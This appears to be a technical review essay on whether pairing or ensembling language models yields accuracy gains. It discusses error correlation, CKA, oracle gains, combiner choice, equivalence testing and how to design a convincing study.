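Both studies find that unadjusted diversity measures are misleading, and both attribute this to accuracy. They seem to conflict largely because they define a successful prediction differently. Ali's formula includes the accuracy gap, so ranking badly matched pairs near the bottom counts as success. Kim removes whatever accuracy can predict and measures what overlap adds. Ali also ranks all the pairs, including the many that lose, whereas Kim tests whether the winners can be found, and they are a small minority of groups.

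Ali and Kim differ on how much overlap helps predict the gain when the accuracies are already known. Ali's figure is −0.85 for the adjusted correlation, and Kim's is −0.43 for double fault. The adjustment only puts pairs with different accuracies on a common scale, so the adjusted correlation can still vary with ability. In Ali's pool, it ranges from 0.65 to 0.78 among the four strongest models and from 0.48 to 0.65 among the six weakest. The weaker models also make more errors for a partner to correct. Both differences between strong and weak models probably contribute to the −0.85. On Ali's other two datasets, the figure was about −0.4, close to Kim's.

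Neither result rules out the other, because Kim studied single answers from three models and Ali studied repeated answers from two models. Ali has released every vote, so anyone could apply Kim's controls to the same pairs and see how much of the −0.85 remains.

### Choosing models by trying them

In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), who are not the oncology researchers, have several models, the proposers, give answers with written reasoning. Another model, the summariser, reads these and gives the final answer. Zhang and Lu's team argue that a proposer's value depends on the other proposers and on the summariser.

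They prove with an example that a measure can fail if it ignores the summariser. The example extends the exclusive-or case to three bits. Two proposers hold one bit each, and the summariser holds the third. With those two proposers, the summariser is always right, even though each proposer alone is right only half the time and the two usually give the same answer. Selecting for accuracy, diversity or mutual information with the right answer would instead pick two other proposers, with which the summariser is right 80% of the time. So no measure that compares only the members can identify the best pair for every combiner.

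Their most successful selection method builds the group one model at a time. At each step, it tests each candidate by adding it to the group and running the summariser on 400 graded questions, then keeps the one that gives the best accuracy. Choosing five proposers this way takes 16,000 calls to the summariser.

The experiments used eight models from 2024 and 2025, each with five different prompts, for a total of 40 proposers. Zhang and colleagues mainly compare their methods with other ways of choosing proposers. Their results also allow a comparison with the best single proposer and with plain votes, in which more accurate proposers get more weight:

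| | AIME (mathematics) | CLadder (causal reasoning) | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single proposer | 0.504 | 0.803 | 0.657 |
| Weighted vote of the best model's five answers | 0.580 | 0.805 | 0.737 |
| Weighted vote of all 40 answers | 0.644 | 0.814 | 0.762 |
| Summariser with the five most accurate proposers | 0.377 | 0.777 | 0.746 |
| Summariser with five proposers chosen by trial | 0.654 | 0.812 | 0.738 |

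Choosing by trial beat the best single proposer on all three tests. But on MMLU-Pro, the best model reached almost the same accuracy by taking a vote over five of its own answers. On CLadder, the advantage over that vote was only 0.007. Other models clearly helped only on AIME, where the advantage was 0.074.

The AIME results also show how much depends on the summariser. A vote of five answers from Gemini 1.5 Pro, the most accurate model there, scored 0.580. When the summariser, Aya, read five Gemini answers, it scored 0.349, worse than any one of them. The five answers included the right one often enough that overlapping errors can't explain the low score. Aya must have made poor use of what it read, and comparing the proposers' errors would not have revealed this.

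These findings are compatible with Kim's. Zhang and colleagues also tried selecting proposers that often disagreed, provided each was at least 40% accurate, but this scored below the best single proposer on AIME and CLadder. Their results show that running the combiner on a few hundred graded questions can identify a good group. Doing so measures the gain itself, so the results don't support using either of the two measures as a substitute.

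### Linking two copies of one model

*The Bicameral Model*, by Flamant, Ghai and Shimizu (2026), links two models through their hidden states at every token. In the main experiments, both were frozen copies of the same small model. One copy, the primary, answered the user, and the other could use a tool, such as a calculator. Small trained networks translated hidden states in both directions, and a trained gate controlled how much of the incoming signal each copy accepted.

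A control removed the second copy but kept the trained networks, which passed the primary's signals back to the primary. This control separates the effect of the second copy and its tool from the effect of extra training. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task and tool | One copy, no tool | Trained networks only | Two linked copies, one with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, calculator | 36.2 | 48.0 | 96.5 |
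| School word problems (GSM8K), calculator | 49.6 | 40.9 | 39.1 |
| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic), constraint solver | 37.5 | 7.5 | 64.7 |

In arithmetic, training alone accounts for about 12 of the 60 points gained. The rest requires the second copy, but it comes from the calculator, since two copies with identical parameters have the same knowledge. The 60-point gain is from the best of 890 ways of choosing which layers to link, so it somewhat overstates the typical gain, although 95.4% of those ways beat the single copy.

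It is less clear that the linked system beats its best member. The single copy in the table has no tool, so a fairer comparison would be with one copy trained to use the tool itself. On the logic puzzles, Flamant and colleagues described the solver's language in a single copy's prompt, but the copy never made a successful query and scored 24.6%. They acknowledge that training the model for this task would probably close the gap.

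On GSM8K, none of the 890 arrangements scored as high as the model alone. Two linked copies of a larger model, Qwen3-4B, with access to Python scored 62.5% on a mathematics test, while a single copy scored 81.6%. The linked system solved 127 problems that the single copy got wrong, so its functional complementarity was positive, but it failed more than 127 problems that the single copy solved.

The usual selection method would have ruled out these pairs. Two copies of one model have a CKA of 1 when they read the same input, and they make the same errors apart from sampling noise. The arithmetic pair still gained 60 points, because one copy had access to something the other did not. Both measures compare models under equal conditions, so they can't detect complementarity that comes from unequal access.

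Flamant and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Ramesh and Li (2025), who inserted one frozen model's activations into another once, in one direction. This worked better than having the models debate in text, and because the method has no trained parameters, added training can't explain the improvement. But a pair can do better than a text debate and still do worse than its stronger member alone.

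### Linking specialists to a language model

The models in *AI Mindmeld* (Golkar, Kovalic and Ho, 2026) hold different knowledge. The paper connects three protein models and three small-molecule models to three language models: the 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, and the much larger Kimi K2.6. All these models stay frozen, and a trained connector writes the protein or small-molecule model's representation into the language model's hidden states at the position of a placeholder in the prompt.

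Kimi was good at answering yes-or-no questions about proteins that the connectors had not encountered in training. Given one protein for which the answer was yes and one for which it was no, Kimi ranked them correctly 92% to 93% of the time. This is much better than guessing, which is all Kimi could do with only the placeholder. The result doesn't show that Kimi improves on the specialist, since a simple classifier trained on the specialist's representation might answer the same questions.

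Questions that no connector was trained on give better evidence of a joint contribution. In one test, Kimi received a protein from one specialist and a compound from another, and had to judge whether the protein catalyses a reaction involving the compound. For unfamiliar compounds, it ranked true pairs above false ones about 57% of the time, and 75% with larger specialists and more elaborate connectors. The connectors were trained separately and never on this kind of question, so training on the combined task can't explain the result. The result depends on both specialists' representations and on Kimi's ability to relate them.

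Golkar and colleagues also gave each language model all three specialists' representations of the same protein. The right baseline for this combination is the best single specialist. Kimi's average score was higher with all three than with its best single specialist, both on the kinds of question used in training and on new ones. The smaller Gemma did worse with all three than with any one of them. The larger Gemma came close to its score with the best single specialist on familiar kinds of question, but did worse on new ones than it did with any single specialist.

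The specialists were the same in every case, so any CKA score or error correlation between them would also have been the same. Only the receiving language model and its connectors changed, and the effect of combining the specialists went from negative to positive. Low similarity between the specialists could at most have shown that a gain was possible.

### CKA as a predictor

None of Kim, Ali, or Zhang and colleagues tested whether CKA between two models predicts the gain from combining them. All their predictors come from the models' answers. There is therefore much less evidence about CKA as a predictor than about error correlation, which has been tested and has a documented failure.

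*When More Foundation Models Means Less* (2026) uses CKA for the related task of choosing encoders (models that turn an input into a list of features) to use together. The method adds the encoders' centred Gram matrices and computes the CKA between their sum and a matrix built from the correct labels, which CKA was also originally used to compare against.

The similarity between two encoders does affect this score. If their Gram matrices have the same overall size, the score for the pair is

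(a + b) / √(2 + 2c),

where a and b are each encoder's CKA with the labels and c is their CKA with each other. Suppose a and b are both 0.5. The pair scores 0.51 if c is 0.9 and 0.67 if c is 0.1, so a dissimilar partner is better. But if the second encoder is unrelated to both the labels and the first encoder, the pair scores 0.35, which is worse than the 0.5 of the first encoder alone. Low CKA between two models counts in a pair's favour here only if both fit the task.

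This score suits tasks with fixed categories. It would need a different target for question answering, because the letter of the right option in a multiple-choice test is arbitrary.

Ali's data would allow a direct test for language models. All ten models have open weights, so a researcher could record their hidden states on the 3,000 SuperGPQA questions, compute debiased CKA for the 45 pairs and compare it with the gains. The important comparison would be among pairs with similar accuracies and oracle gains, because the oracle gain alone already ranks those pairs with a correlation of 0.92.

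However, a vote uses only the models' answers, so CKA might do better at predicting the gain from a link between their hidden states. Testing this would take more compute because each pair needs its own trained link. Golkar and colleagues trained each link to the smaller Gemma in about three hours on a single graphics processor, so a test on several dozen pairs of small models would be feasible.

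## What a finding of too much convergence would show

A "negative result" could mean two very different things. A study might find that frontier models are now so alike that pairing them brings no worthwhile gain, which would be a reason to use just one. Or it might test for convergence and not find it, which could look like a reason to use two.

### When a study finds no convergence

Low similarity doesn't show that two models will help each other, since a weak model can differ greatly from a strong one and still add nothing. A low score may also be due to chance. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) simulated pairs of classifiers with a true error consistency of 0.5. Even with 400 questions, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide, and it was wider for classifiers that were nearly always right.

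Small tests can also make accurate models look less alike than they are. Error consistency is zero whenever one model makes no errors and the other makes some. A model with a true accuracy of 98% has a 13% chance of answering all of 100 questions correctly, so comparing two such models on 100 questions will sometimes give a score of zero, however similar they are. Klein and colleagues found that this biases estimates downwards when tests are short and accuracy is high. Anyone who reports low error consistency between frontier models should therefore give its confidence interval.

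### From "too alike" to "not worth pairing"

A finding that frontier models are too alike needs closer examination, because people may act on it. Suppose a study finds high CKA and strongly correlated errors. To conclude that pairing frontier models is not worth it, one has to assume that:

1. CKA and error correlation track complementarity.
2. The questions left room for a gain.
3. The combiner was good enough to achieve any gain that was available.
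4. The pairs in the study represent the other pairs people might use.

Not every study depends on all four assumptions. A researcher who builds the combination and measures its accuracy does not have to infer anything from CKA or error correlation. If the study only compares errors, the researcher does not have to justify a choice of combiner, but has to argue that no combiner could have done better.

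### Do the measurements track complementarity?

There is good reason to doubt that too much convergence rules out a useful pairing. Plain error correlation barely predicted which of Ali's pairs would gain from a weighted vote, and nobody appears to have tested CKA as a predictor for language models. Two linked copies of one model gained 60 points in arithmetic, although the pair would have been rejected on either measurement.

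Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found a similar result with another kind of task, Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to determine exactly. They gave the problems to 15 open-weight models and combined the estimates by taking the geometric mean. Across mixtures of five models, the combined error was closely related to the members' average error (correlation 0.98) and barely related to how correlated their errors were (−0.10). Accuracy was bound to matter a great deal here, because these figures concern the combined error rather than the improvement over the best member.

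For a pair of models with known accuracies, error correlation determines the oracle gain exactly, so it doesn't have to predict anything. If two models are each 95% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the oracle gain is 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.019. No router, vote or cascade can add more than 1.9 percentage points on those questions. If that gain is worth less than the second model costs, the case against adding the model holds without CKA.

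This reply applies only to selection combiners, because a high CKA doesn't rule out a gain from a trained link between the models' hidden states. It also applies only to pairs of models.

### Did the questions leave room for a gain?

The same models can look redundant or complementary depending on the questions. The oracle gain of Chen's 15 models was nearly three times as large on MMLU-Pro as on older benchmarks, so a study using only those older benchmarks would have found little reason to combine models. The oracle gain is also zero on questions that every model gets wrong. A test on a single subject can miss complementarity between a model that is better at mathematics and one that is better at law.

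Many users' questions are easy, which can be a sound reason not to buy a second model. If one model correctly answers 98% of a company's customer queries, a second can add at most 2 percentage points, and how the models compare on research mathematics makes no difference to the company. But the gain is small because the first model already answers nearly all of the company's questions, so it doesn't show that the models have converged.

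A small oracle gain can mean that the better model makes few errors or that the two models fail on the same questions. Reporting the gain as a share of the better model's errors helps to separate these explanations. A gain of 1 percentage point is half the errors of a model that is 98% accurate, but only a tenth of the errors of one that is 90% accurate. In the first case, the other model could correct many of the errors, but there are few of them. In the second case, both models fail on nine tenths of the questions that the better one gets wrong.

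### Was the combiner good enough?

A combination of complementary models can still fail because of the combiner. Chen's routers received only the question, not the models' answers. Chen could train them only on the pool of 15 models, because the records for the pool of 67 don't include the prompts. Kim tested votes and deliberately left out routers, judges and other trained methods.

A fault in the software can also look like a failure of the models. Fortuna and Bertalanič had models revise their estimates after seeing their teammates' estimates. The program misread some numbers in scientific notation, so in 32.6% of the mixed teams at least one model saw a number that its teammate had not given. Across all the mixed teams, revision increased the error by a statistically significant 0.088 orders of magnitude. Without the affected teams, the increase was 0.012, with a confidence interval that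 included zero. Fortuna and Bertalanič drew no conclusion about debate between different models, but a researcher who had missed the fault might have concluded that the models misled each other.

If the oracle gain is too small, improving a selection combiner won't help. Even a large oracle gain is of no use to someone who has to choose a system today if nobody knows how to achieve it. Failure by several different combiners would be good evidence that current methods don't work, especially if the same methods succeeded with a pair known to be complementary. But a better combiner could overturn that conclusion even if the models stayed the same.

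### Do the pairs represent the rest?

A pool of 67 models contains 2,211 pairs, and a user needs only one good pair, so the average similarity of all the pairs is weak evidence about the best one. A finding of convergence also depends on which models are in the pool. Chen's larger pool excludes variants designed purely for reasoning, and most comparisons of frontier models cover general-purpose models that compete on the same benchmarks.

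Pairs that combine a frontier model with a weaker one may behave quite differently. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges would provide as much statistical information as a group of n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

On one dataset, six frontier judges were equivalent to 1.88 independent ones. Adding five smaller open-weight judges raised the figure to 3.83. However, the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, while the majority vote of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right 93.3% of the time. On a second dataset, the eleven judges did better than the three, at 71.3% against 68.0%. A result for frontier pairs therefore can't show whether a frontier model should have a weaker but less similar partner.

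The difficulty is manageable if the conclusion is about specific models. Eight leading models form only 28 pairs, and each model has to answer the questions only once, so testing every pair takes little more work than testing the eight models. Luck will make the best of the 28 pairs look better than it is, so the researcher should test that pair again on new questions.

Fortuna and Bertalanič ran a search of this kind over all 4,928 mixtures of two to five of their models. By the point estimates, 4.0% of the mixtures had a smaller error than their own best member. None did significantly better than a team of five answers from the study's most accurate model. This is fairly strong evidence about those models on those problems, but it may not apply to frontier models, because the models tested had 3 to 72 billion parameters and ran with their extended reasoning modes turned off.

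### Other explanations for finding no gain

If a study finds no gain from pairing, the models' similarity is only one possible cause.

| Possible explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| The models fail on the same questions | On hard questions with checked answers, B is almost never right where A is wrong, although the models are about equally accurate |
| B's competence is nested in A's | B is almost never right where A is wrong, but A is often right where B is wrong |
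| There were too few questions | The confidence interval still includes gains that would be worth having |
| The questions were too easy | A's error rate is close to the smallest gain that would be worth having |
| The answer key is wrong | Experts find that the models were right on many of the apparent joint failures |
| The grading program misread answers | Regrading the same answers changes the accuracies substantially |
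| The prompt confused both models | Rewording it removes many of the joint failures |
| The combiner was too weak | The oracle gain is large, and the combiner also fails with a pair known to be complementary |
| The CKA score was inflated | It stays high when the researcher shuffles the inputs |

Model B is nested in model A if A correctly answers every question that B does. Nesting is a good reason not to use B, but it reflects a difference in ability, because two equally accurate models can be nested only if they fail on exactly the same questions.

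Grading can have a larger effect than any real difference between the models. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for finding the final answer in one model's replies to school mathematics problems, and the recorded accuracy of the same replies rose from 0.232 to 0.566.

Wrong reference answers may matter less. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their Fermi problems for possible errors in the reference answer. Removing those problems changed the models' average error per problem by only 5.3%, so wrong reference answers were not the main source of the shared error.

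### How alike is too alike?

A correlation of 0.5 can seem high or low depending on the comparison. One possible standard is independent errors. Hossain and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 all made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By this standard, they are very similar. But almost every pair of language models would fail this test, so it can't show which pairs are worth using.

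The comparison still helps correct unrealistic expectations. Fortuna and Bertalanič calculated that a team of 30 answers from one model would reduce the error by 74% to 79% if the answers were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low on each problem. The actual teams achieved a median reduction of 1.7%.

Klein and colleagues interpret error consistency more intuitively. For two equally accurate models, A and B, it equals the share of A's results that B would have to copy if the rest of B's results were independent of A's. Suppose both models are 95% accurate and their error consistency is 0.5. In 1,000 questions, A makes 50 errors. B copies 25 of them and gets about 24 of the other 25 questions right, so the oracle gain is 0.024.

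Models A and B are too convergent, in the most natural sense of the term, if B's errors correlate with A's as strongly as A's errors correlate across two attempts at the same questions. A user could then replace B with a second call to A. The evidence suggests that different models are not yet that similar. In Chen's comparison, the correlation was 0.80 for repeated answers from the same model and 0.42 for different models. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's, which correlates the sizes of errors, the figures were 0.906 and 0.591.

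This standard depends on how the researcher runs the model. Without random sampling, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, and any other model looks different by comparison. Small changes to a model, however, can lower the same-model correlation. Singh compared two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, compressed by different methods, on 1,000 mathematics problems. Their accuracies were 74.3% and 73.7%, but exactly one of them was right on 17.7% of the problems. The implied error correlation is 0.54, lower than for some pairs of models from different developers. This was the most extreme of Singh's eight comparisons, but it shows why a researcher should measure the same-model correlation on the same questions and with the same settings as the rest of the study.

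**The cost of a second model.** A user may care only about whether the gain is worth more than it costs. Let c be the extra cost per question, v the value of turning a wrong answer into a right one, and s the share of the oracle gain that the combiner achieves. If both models have error rate e, pairing them pays only when their error correlation r satisfies

r < 1 − (c / v) / (s × e(1 − e)).

Suppose the second model costs one cent per question and a corrected answer is worth two dollars. The gain then has to exceed 0.005, and the highest acceptable correlation is:

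| Error rate of each model | Combiner achieves half the oracle gain | Combiner achieves a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| 5% | 0.79 | None, even with independent errors |
| 2% | 0.49 | None, even with independent errors |

A correlation of 0.6 is therefore acceptable in three of the six cases and too high in the other three, so no single threshold for "too convergent" suits every user.

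Prices differ even more than correlations do. In June 2026, Chen listed GPT-5.5 at $30 per million output tokens, Claude Opus 4.8 at $25 and DeepSeek V4 Flash at $0.18. If all three write replies of the same length, adding Opus to GPT-5.5 raises the output cost by 83%, while adding DeepSeek raises it by 0.6%. DeepSeek could therefore easily be worth adding for a gain too small to justify Opus, if it could provide that gain.

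The cost standard is right for deciding whether to pair two models, and the same-model standard is better for deciding whether convergence is why a pair fails. A study needs both, because money spent on model B could instead buy more answers from model A.

### What zero out of 200 shows

Suppose A is the more accurate model, and a researcher finds no question among 200 that only B gets right. The estimated oracle gain is zero, but the true gain may be larger. If the true gain is g, the chance of seeing no such question is (1 − g)^200. Setting this to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of

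g = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) = 0.0149.

The data are therefore compatible with an oracle gain of about 1.5 points. If A is 95% accurate, a gain of that size would correct 30% of its errors. The table shows how the bound changes with more questions.

| Questions | Questions only B gets right | Estimated oracle gain (points) | Upper bound (points) | Upper bound as a share of A's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
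| 200 | 0 | 0 | 1.49 | 30% |
| 200 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.35 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 21% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 17% |

For a pair, counting these questions directly gives a tighter bound than Chen's test, which starts from a lower limit on the joint failure rate. If A got 10 of the 200 questions wrong and B also missed all 10, that lower limit would be 2.7%. Subtracting it from A's 5% error rate leaves a possible gain of up to 2.3 points, compared with 1.5 from the direct count, even if we treat A's error rate as known exactly. However, Chen's test works for a pool of any size.

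### Testing for a gain too small to matter

Researchers often report that there is no difference when a test finds no statistically significant one. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* calls this a fundamental misinterpretation, because a real effect can also be non-significant if the sample is small or the data vary a lot. In a study of 50 questions, for example, the result would almost always be non-significant whether the true gain was 1 point or zero.

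An *equivalence test* reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring evidence that any effect is too small to matter. As Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests*, the researcher first sets a margin based on the smallest effect worth having. The researcher then usually runs two one-sided tests, one to reject an effect above the margin and one to reject an equally large effect in the other direction. The researcher can conclude that any effect is negligible only if both tests reject.

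The margin should depend on the intended use. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine, where patients rate back pain on a 100-millimetre scale. They report feeling slightly better at a change of 9 millimetres, so a smaller change may not matter to them. For a pair of models, the corresponding margin is the gain that covers the cost of the second model.

The researcher also has to set the margin before seeing the results, since almost any result will pass with a wide enough margin. A reviewer of *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models' activations, suggested a margin of 7 percentage points after the main results were in, and all five comparisons passed. *PRISM* labels this analysis exploratory and notes that nobody had independently established that differences below 7 points were negligible.

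Preset margins are rare in related work. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed language model was as good as the original and found that none had a numerical margin set in advance. If users' costs differ too much for them to agree on a margin, a researcher can report the smallest margin that the data would support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. For the oracle gain, that margin is the upper bound in the table above, which each user can compare with their own costs.

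### How many questions a study needs

Suppose the margin is 1 point and the true oracle gain is 0.5 points. A researcher would need about 1,940 questions for an 80% chance of putting the upper bound below the margin. The pair would pass if B alone was right on at most 12 of them.

A test of the realised gain usually needs more questions, because the combination can lose right answers as well as gain them. Singh gives a formula for comparing two systems on the same questions:

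n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m².

Here m is the margin and d is the share of questions on which exactly one of the two systems, A alone or the combination, is right. The invented router corrected 4.5% of the answers and made 2.0% wrong, so d was 0.065. For a combination with the same d but no true gain, the formula gives about 1,000 questions for a margin of 2 points, 4,000 for 1 point and 16,000 for half a point. Any true gain brings the result closer to the margin and raises the number of questions needed.

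Singh describes the formula as giving 80% power for the two-sided test. But if the true difference is zero, each one-sided test succeeds 80% of the time, and both succeed only about 60% of the time. An 80% chance that both succeed would take nearly 40% more questions. A researcher who wants to conclude that pairing isn't worth it needs only to reject gains above the margin, and the formula is right for that one-sided test.

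### A study that could support the conclusion

A convincing study would name its models, margin and combiners in advance. It would use questions with free-form answers, because lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests create an oracle gain that no combiner can achieve. The questions should cover several subjects and be hard enough that the best model gets at least 10% to 20% wrong. With a margin of 1 point, the study would need at least 4,000 test questions, plus separate questions to train the combiner.

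Experts would check the answers for the joint failures and for a random sample of the other questions. The researchers should also report how much the results change with stricter or more lenient grading. Chen's joint failure rate of 12.7% on free-form science questions was based on the graders' majority verdict. The rate was 24.1% when all the graders had to accept an answer and 3.8% when one was enough.

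Only 79 of Chen's 130 free-form questions had complete results, partly because some models ran out of tokens before they answered. The other 51 tended to be harder, so leaving them out probably made joint failures look rarer than they were.

For open-weight models, the researchers would compute debiased CKA at several layers and compare it with two controls. The first would be data shuffled so that the inputs no longer match, as Murphy and colleagues recommend, and here the researchers should shuffle within each subject. The second would be untrained models with the same architectures, which would show how much of the score comes from training. This part of the study would have to exclude closed models, but the conclusion about selection combiners doesn't depend on it.

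Each model would answer every question several times. The error correlation between one model's repeated answers provides an upper reference for the correlation between different models. If two models come close to it, they are too alike for sampling from both to add much over sampling repeatedly from one. If they stay well below it and combining them still produces no gain, an explanation other than convergence is more likely.

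The researchers could also test the combiner on a pair of models that should complement each other. They could take two copies of one open-weight model, train one further on chemistry and the other on law, and test them on a mixture of chemistry and law questions. A combiner that can't improve on the better copy is too weak to show anything about frontier models. To make the test demanding, they could add questions on which the copies perform identically, until the oracle gain is only two or three times the margin.

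The combiner should see the question and the models' answers and reasoning, and the researchers should train it on separate questions. They should then train an identical combiner on two answers from A, giving both systems the same total compute. The difference between the two systems is what B adds beyond a second attempt by A. If B uses less compute than A, the system that uses only A should get fewer or shorter attempts to keep the totals equal. For a trained link between hidden states, the control connects A to a second copy of itself.

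If the upper bound on the oracle gain is below the margin, the researchers can conclude that no selection combiner would make that pair worthwhile on such questions. If the oracle gain is large but the realised gain is below the margin, they can conclude only that the combiners they tried are not worth using. For trained links, even a very good study supports only this weaker conclusion, because no comparable upper bound is known.

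Such a study would be affordable. If eight models each answered 4,000 questions five times, they would produce 160,000 answers. At 1,000 output tokens per answer and $25 per million tokens, the answers would cost about $4,000. Models that reason at length could cost many times more, and checking the answers would probably cost more than producing them.

### How quickly the result would go out of date

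New releases would soon replace the models in the study, and a result for the old pairs wouldn't show how often new pairs fail together. Chen's June 2026 pool included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3. By September, Hossain and colleagues were reporting results for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

Answers collected under one model name may come from different versions of the model. Kim collected answers through OpenRouter, a service that passes each request to one of several hosting companies, and didn't record which company answered. Hosts may run differently compressed versions of an open-weight model, and Singh's comparison shows that compression can change which questions a model gets right while barely changing its accuracy.

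Chen followed a series of 18 models released between March 2024 and February 2026, during which the lowest cost per correct answer fell by a factor of about 14. Users who always switched to the best model would have ended up 33 points more accurate on MMLU-Pro than those who stayed with the best model of 2024, but only 1 point more accurate on the easier GSM8K. The case for pairing models could become stronger or weaker, because lower prices make a small gain worth paying for, while higher accuracy leaves fewer errors for a second model to correct.

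Updating the error comparison takes fairly little work if the researchers keep every model's graded answers, because they then have to test only the new model. They would still need to retrain the combiners and eventually replace the questions, either because developers have trained on them or because the best model gets too few wrong.
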